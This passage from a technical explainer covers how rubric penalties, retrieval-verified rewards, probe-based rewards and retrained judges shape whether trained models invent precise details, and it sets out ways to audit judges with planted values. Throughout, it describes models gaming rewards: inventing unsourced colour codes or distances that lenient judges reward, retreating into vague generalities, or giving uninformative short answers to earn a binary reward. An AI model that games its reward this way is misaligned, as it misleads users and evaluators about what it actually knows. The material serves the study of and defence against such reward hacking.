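Penalties can also discourage correct details. Under the fourth version without the exemption for measuring tools, the earlier reviewer's review with 20 measured values is worth 9. A judge with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per value would pass it 67 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 6.0. The same reviewer would score 7 by giving no values at all. Training would therefore push the model to stop using its measuring tool, which would raise its scores but make its reviews less useful.

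With only three measured values, the expected score is 0.98³ × 9, or about 8.5, so including a few is still worthwhile. The gate mainly discourages adding more values than the bonus requires.

A model could also respond by attaching "possibly" and "it is hard to tell" to everything. One of the 20 candidates written for Chen and colleagues fails responses that overuse words such as "maybe" and "could be" when the visual evidence is clear. Under it, "The car is red" is better than "It appears that the vehicle might be red in color". The researchers left it out of their reward, but its condition that the evidence be clear is useful. On the sign-up page, "the button might be some kind of blue" is a needless hedge because anyone can see that it is blue, but "The padding looks like 20 to 30 pixels" is a fair one.

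Without that condition, a rule against hedging would penalise honest estimates and make invented values more attractive. A reference answer can have a similar effect. The people who checked Wei and colleagues' reference descriptions preferred to delete an unclear object rather than keep a phrase like "a blurry object". This keeps errors out of the reference, but a rubric based on it will have no criterion that rewards a careful description of something unclear.

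The results reported for these rubrics don't show whether penalties made any model vaguer. Researchers could find out by training one model with a penalty and one without, then counting the supported and invented details in each model's answers. If both counts were lower for the model trained with the penalty, it would have learned to avoid details in general.

The best protection against vagueness is probably to make supported details worth more than silence. Suppose the rubric combines the versions above as follows, for each of colour, spacing and typeface:

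> Give 2/3 of a point for an exact value with a source. Give 1/3 of a point for a marked estimate, or for "cannot be determined" with the missing material named. Give nothing if the response offers no value. Deduct 3 points for an exact value stated as fact without a source. Quote the value and its source, or write "no source found".

With a judge that catches 20 per cent of inventions, wrongly flags 2 per cent of sourced values and recognises marked estimates correctly, the expected points for each detail are:

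| What the response gives | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| A measured value with its source | 0.98 × 0.67 − 0.02 × 3 | 0.59 |
| A marked estimate | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No value | 0 | 0 |
| An invented value | 0.80 × 0.67 − 0.20 × 3 | −0.07 |

This ranks answers in the order a reader would want, with measurements first, then estimates, then no answer, and invented values last. Half credit for estimates still leaves room for lazy answers, so the judge has to reject a range such as "0 to 500 pixels", as well as "cannot be determined" when the value is printed on the page.

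The scheme still works with a somewhat weaker judge. If the detection rate is 10 per cent, an invented value earns 0.30 points on average, more than silence but slightly less than an estimate. Below about 9 per cent, inventing earns more than estimating, so the case for a 3-point deduction depends on knowing accurately how often the judge catches an invention.

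## How can the details be checked, and the judge tested?

How much to deduct for an invented detail depends on how often the judge catches one. An evaluator can raise that rate by checking every exact detail before anyone awards points, and can measure it by planting invented details in responses and seeing whether the scores drop.

### Checking one detail at a time

The check has five steps:

1. Copy every exact detail from the response, with the words around it.
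2. List the material that could support each one, and note whether the reviewer had it.
3. Verify the detail with code where possible, by sampling the pixel, reading the stylesheet or searching the source text.
4. Label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Only then apply the rubric.

A pattern search will find colour codes and numbers followed by "px", but finding typeface names and figures written as words requires a model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tell their extractor model to copy claims exactly, even ones that look false, but also to pull out the factual claim behind wording such as "might be". In a design review, the second instruction would turn an honest estimate into a definite claim, so the extractor should keep the hedge.

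Take response B's colour code and distance. The reviewer had only a screenshot, while the checker has the same screenshot and a pixel-sampling tool.

To check the colour, a program samples a few dozen points inside the button, away from the label and the edges, and takes the median, which is #2F7AE5. A tolerance of 3 units in each of red, green and blue allows for light image compression.

To measure the distance, the program scans across the form until the colour changes, and finds the two edges 48 pixels apart. Each edge could be off by one pixel, so the tolerance is 2 pixels.

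| | Colour code | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in response B | "#3B82F6" | "24px" |
| Measured value | #2F7AE5 | 48 screenshot pixels |
| Tolerance | 3 units per channel | 2 screenshot pixels |
| Difference | 12, 8 and 17 units | None at double density, unknown otherwise |
| Label | Contradicted | Supported at double density, otherwise unverifiable |
| Did the reviewer have a source? | No | No |

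The label for the distance depends on whether the task states the display's pixel density, because the same gap would be 48 CSS pixels at a density of 1 but 32 at a density of 1.5.

The last row of the table keeps a lucky guess from earning credit, even if the checker's tool shows that "24px" is correct. Lucky matches will be much more common for distances than for colours. The colour tolerance allows 343 codes out of 16.8 million, while the distance tolerance allows anything from 23 to 25 CSS pixels. Many designers choose 24, so a model that always wrote "24px" would often pass.

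To check the numbers in a summary or research answer, a program should search the sources for each one, treating "1,200" and "1200" as the same number. A person or model then has to read the sentence it finds, because a matching number may describe something else.

### Rewarding answers that survive a fact-check

Chen and colleagues built a check of this general kind into training (they are not the team behind *RuCL*). Their reward has only two values:

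r = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

A response with one wrong date therefore gets no credit, as with the gate in the previous section. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with them in a single pass. This made the process two to four times as fast as VeriScore, which extracts and verifies each claim separately. The researchers ran four copies of the checker on a cluster of eight H100 processors.

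The table compares three rewards for training Qwen3-8B. The two error columns give the percentage of claims in long answers that are wrong and the percentage of short answers that are wrong. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares the model's answers with another model's, and the scores here are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
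|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| A judge's rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary, retrieval-verified | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The judge's rating is the most relevant comparison for fabricated precision. Training on this rating made long answers less accurate, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a response's only factual error raised the judge's score by 0.1 out of 10. They conclude that the judge gave more weight to detailed elaboration than to accuracy.

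Most of the improvement in short answers came from declining to answer. The trained model declined 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and 27.5 per cent of those in GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. It gave slightly fewer correct answers as a result. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was the same as before training or marginally higher, so training had not made it less able to answer correctly.

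The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model stopped making were wrong. This is better for readers, but a judge that counts details would find fewer than half as many.

VeriScore rewards a model for the share of its claims that have support. The researchers found that the model raised this share by sticking to safe generalities, and that it also added true but irrelevant facts. Penalties for invented details might cause the same vagueness.

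The binary reward can fail in a similar way. When the researchers set too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10 per cent, which partly explains why the model kept those abilities.

### Rewards read from inside the model

Searching the web for every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the searching with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

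The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label about 5 million claims written by Gemma 3 12B. It checked each claim twice, and they kept a label only if both checks agreed. They then trained four probes on Gemma's internal activity. One finds the claims in a text, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate passes a threshold, the system prompts Gemma to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The other two probes grade corrections and retractions, and their grades form the main part of the reward.

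During training, the grading probes run on a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its reward just by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly.

The reported reduction in hallucinations is 58 per cent, but this applies to the trained model working with the probes, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The averages per answer show where it comes from:

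| Setting | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful corrections and subtracting new errors | 7.4 |

Training alone accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. The corrections themselves add 13, and inserting them into the text adds another 35, seemingly because the model then writes more carefully. A developer who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points from training. Inserted corrections also help the untrained model. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the effect on that model's later text at 24.9 per cent.

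The method is cheap once the probes exist. The researchers spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The company's summary gives roughly $2,500 for the whole 360-step run, which conflicts with the paper's figure. Neither the paper's figure nor the company's seems to include the cost of labelling the 5 million claims.

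The answers did not become noticeably less detailed. The model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training and 63.4 after, or 59.1 with corrections inserted. Gemini preferred the trained model's uncorrected answers to the original model's in 50.9 per cent of 999 comparisons, nearly a tie. But in about 3 per cent of answers with inserted corrections, a mistaken correction derailed the rest of the text.

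The system also became too ready to abandon true claims. The probes wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. Gemma stood by roughly a third of these before training and almost none afterwards, probably because maintaining a flagged claim was never rewarded. A design reviewer trained in the same way might withdraw a colour code that it had properly measured.

### Claims that no source can settle

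Neither system penalises a claim merely for lacking support. Chen and colleagues instruct their checker to give full marks to information that the documents don't mention, as long as it contradicts nothing. No web page gives the padding of this sign-up form, so "24px" would always pass.

This leniency is sensible because ten saved web pages can't cover every true statement. It may do little harm for biographies, because a model that is unsure of a date can't predict whether the documents will contradict it. But the documents never contradict details invented about a private screenshot, so they don't deter a model from inventing them.

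Prasad and colleagues give the separate label "insufficient information" to claims that the search could not settle or on which the two checks disagreed. These make up 11.6 per cent of the claims in their training data. The 58 per cent figure excludes them because it counts only claims that Gemini labelled as not supported.

Probes might still have an advantage here, since they could flag "24px" if the model's internal activity showed that it was guessing. But Prasad and colleagues trained and tested their probes on facts that a web search could confirm or refute, so this remains a guess.

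A retrieval-based checker would need a stricter rule for exact details. It would have to fail any response that states a colour code, distance or statistic with no source in the supplied material. If the rule covered every claim, it would penalise sound background knowledge. Limiting it to details that general knowledge can't supply, such as the measurements of a particular page, would avoid most of that harm.

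### Retraining the judge

Code can't check everything, so a judge still has to read the labels and weigh the rest of the response. Developers can try to correct the judge's weaknesses by training it on attractive answers that it should reject.

Park and colleagues made 8,504 such examples in two ways. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 invented a similar request and wrote a polished answer to it, which became the bad answer to the original request. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact or an omission. The researchers threw out examples that two existing judges both got right, because these would have taught the new judge little.

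They added the examples to the training data of their Llama 3 8B judge. They also used the examples to adjust the reward model FsfairX, by training an intermediate model and merging it with the original. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favoured the better answer.

| Test | Llama judge before | Llama judge after | FsfairX before | FsfairX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (28 verdicts) | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
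| Missing text (26 verdicts) | 34.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Length (34 verdicts) | 76.5 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| Familiar knowledge (24 verdicts) | 75.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 |
| All six biases (160 verdicts) | 66.3 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 77.5 |

The Llama judge went from 9 correct verdicts on missing texts to 24, which is far too large an increase to be chance. FsfairX's score fell by a single pair of answers, counted once in each order, on both missing texts and concreteness. Its drop of four pairs out of twelve on familiar knowledge, where the wrong answer repeats something well known, is more concerning.

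The Llama judge's improvement is surprising because neither method was designed to produce summaries of missing texts. Park and colleagues had tried asking GPT-4 for answers with a particular bias, but the results were too easy to reject. They suggest the judge may have learned to concentrate on errors, or to reject qualities typical of GPT-4, which wrote most of the bad answers. A judge that had learned only to reject GPT-4's style would not necessarily reject invented details from another model.

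They also warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias. In design reviews, a judge might distrust every colour code, including measured ones.

In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues targeted particular biases more directly. They generated rejected answers that contain a chosen bias, then used them to train two kinds of judge. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write out their verdicts, and contrastive learning, which pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart, for reward models. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving general judging ability. The biases they covered include concreteness but not missing sources, so a judge could improve on all of them and still accept an unsourced detail like "#3B82F6".

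Training data for that fault would need pairs of examples containing the same value, one with a tool record that contains it and one without. A judge could not get both right by always rewarding or always penalising colour codes, so it would have to check for the source. No published dataset for design reviews appears to be built this way.

### An audit with planted details

Any evaluator can test a judge, retrained or not, without access to its internals. The evaluator starts with responses that the judge normally grades and makes copies with known changes.

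| Change | Example | A judge that checks support | A judge that rewards specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unsupported detail | "a mid-blue button" becomes "a #3B82F6 button" | Same score or lower | Higher |
| Remove an unsupported detail | The reverse | Same score or higher | Lower |
| Remove a supported detail | "48 pixels, as measured" becomes "wide, as measured" | Lower | Lower |
| Substitute a wrong value for a supported one | "48 pixels" becomes "31 pixels" | Lower | Same |
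| Reword without changing the meaning | "a mid-blue button" becomes "a medium-blue button" | Same | Same |

Insertion directly measures the reward for fabricated precision. Removal tests whether taking out precise details lowers the score. Its two forms also expose a judge that penalizes all exact values, since such a judge would raise the score when a measured value is removed. Substitution tests whether the judge compares values with the evidence. If the judge has the tool record and still scores "31 pixels" as high as "48 pixels", it is giving points for the presence of a number.

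It also helps to replace one unsupported value with another. If the score stays the same, the specific digits don't affect it. If the score rises for common values such as 24 and falls for 23, the judge favors familiar values.

The rewording set measures how much scores move when nothing important has changed. The FOCUS results showed that harmless edits often affect verdicts, so an evaluator should compare the insertion effect with this baseline instead of with zero.

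Length needs tight control, and the evaluator can keep each edited copy within about 5 per cent of the original's length by replacing words instead of adding them. Zhou and colleagues accepted pairs in which the worse answer was up to twice as long as the better one. That is reasonable when different models wrote the answers, but here the evaluator controls the edit.

The inserted values should look like ones that models produce. A simple method is to borrow them from reviews of other pages, so they are plausible but very unlikely to fit the page under review. A person should then check a sample to confirm that the sentences read naturally and that the values don't appear in any supplied material. The evaluator should keep copies even when a strong judge disagrees with the expected verdict, because discarding them removed some of the most interesting cases from JudgeBiasBench.

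#### Pairing and uncertainty

Each altered copy should be compared with its own original, under the same rubric and settings but in a separate call, so that the judge never sees the two together. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the general quality of the response. For n pairs with an average difference D and a standard deviation s, the approximate 95 per cent interval is:

D ± 1.96 × s / √n

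Suppose 200 insertions raise the score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The interval runs from 0.19 to 0.61, so the inventions raise the judge's scores. Comparing 200 plain reviews with 200 different reviews containing invented values would have given a wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.79, if scores in each group had a standard deviation of 2. To subtract the rewording baseline, the evaluator can make both copies of each response and use the difference between their scores in the same formula.

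This assumes the pairs are independent. If the 200 reviews cover only 20 pages, the evaluator should first average the differences for each page and treat the audit as having 20 results. Grading every copy three times and averaging the scores reduces random variation in the judge, but the audit still has 200 pairs, not 600.

Some judges give only a pass or a fail. Then the useful numbers are the changes in each direction: b verdicts that go from fail to pass after an insertion, and c that go from pass to fail. McNemar's test, which Zhou and colleagues also use, asks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce:

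χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 34 changes one way and 10 the other, the test statistic is 23² / 44, or about 12. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Counting verdict changes in both directions can change the conclusion about bias. In JudgeBiasBench, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a Bias Sensitivity Rate of 11.4 per cent, with a narrow interval of 10.2 to 12.7. Much of that rate probably reflected instability rather than bias, because 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right. The difference fell just short of significance, with a test statistic of about 3.6.

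The insertion set also measures the detection rate used to set the previous section's penalties. Suppose the judge flags 18 of 100 planted details. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages from small samples, runs from about 12 to 27 per cent. If a detail is worth 2/3 of a point, the penalty needed to deter invention is between 1.8 and 5.0 points, which is too wide a range to justify a deduction of 3. If the judge flags 72 of 400, the interval narrows to between 15 and 22 per cent, and the penalty range to between 2.4 and 3.9 points. A cautious rubric writer would use the top of the range, after measuring how many correct values the judge flags by mistake.

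### Comparing the judge with experts

An audit shows how a judge reacts to planted changes, but an evaluator needs expert grades to check whether its ordinary scores are right. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of setting up a judge on four collections of expert-graded work: essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to make models produce harmful content. It measured normalised mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's score and the expert's, put on a common scale. A judge that differed from the expert by an average of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale would have an error of 12 per cent.

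Giving the judge one complete rubric worked best. It reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. In several cases it matched or beat a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

That result is a reason to be cautious about scoring a response by adding up dozens of verdicts on individual details. It doesn't count against the checking procedure, because sampling a pixel produces a measurement rather than another opinion to average. A reasonable compromise is to check the details separately, then give the list of labels to a judge that scores the whole response with one rubric. The evaluator would have to test whether this beats a fully itemised score for design reviews.

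Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to validate their judges against experts before using them. To check for fabricated precision, the experts need the stylesheet or a measuring tool, because a designer with only the screenshot can't confirm the color code "#3B82F6" either. At least two experts should grade each response so that the evaluator can see how much they differ.

The average gap also doesn't show whether the judge scores too high or too low. A judge could be within half a point of the experts overall and still give every response with invented values half a point too much. The evaluator should subtract the expert's score from the judge's and average the differences separately for responses with and without unsupported details. If the judge will be used as a reward, the evaluator should repeat the comparison during training on the model's latest responses, because the model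 may by then be inventing kinds of details that nobody thought to plant in the test.
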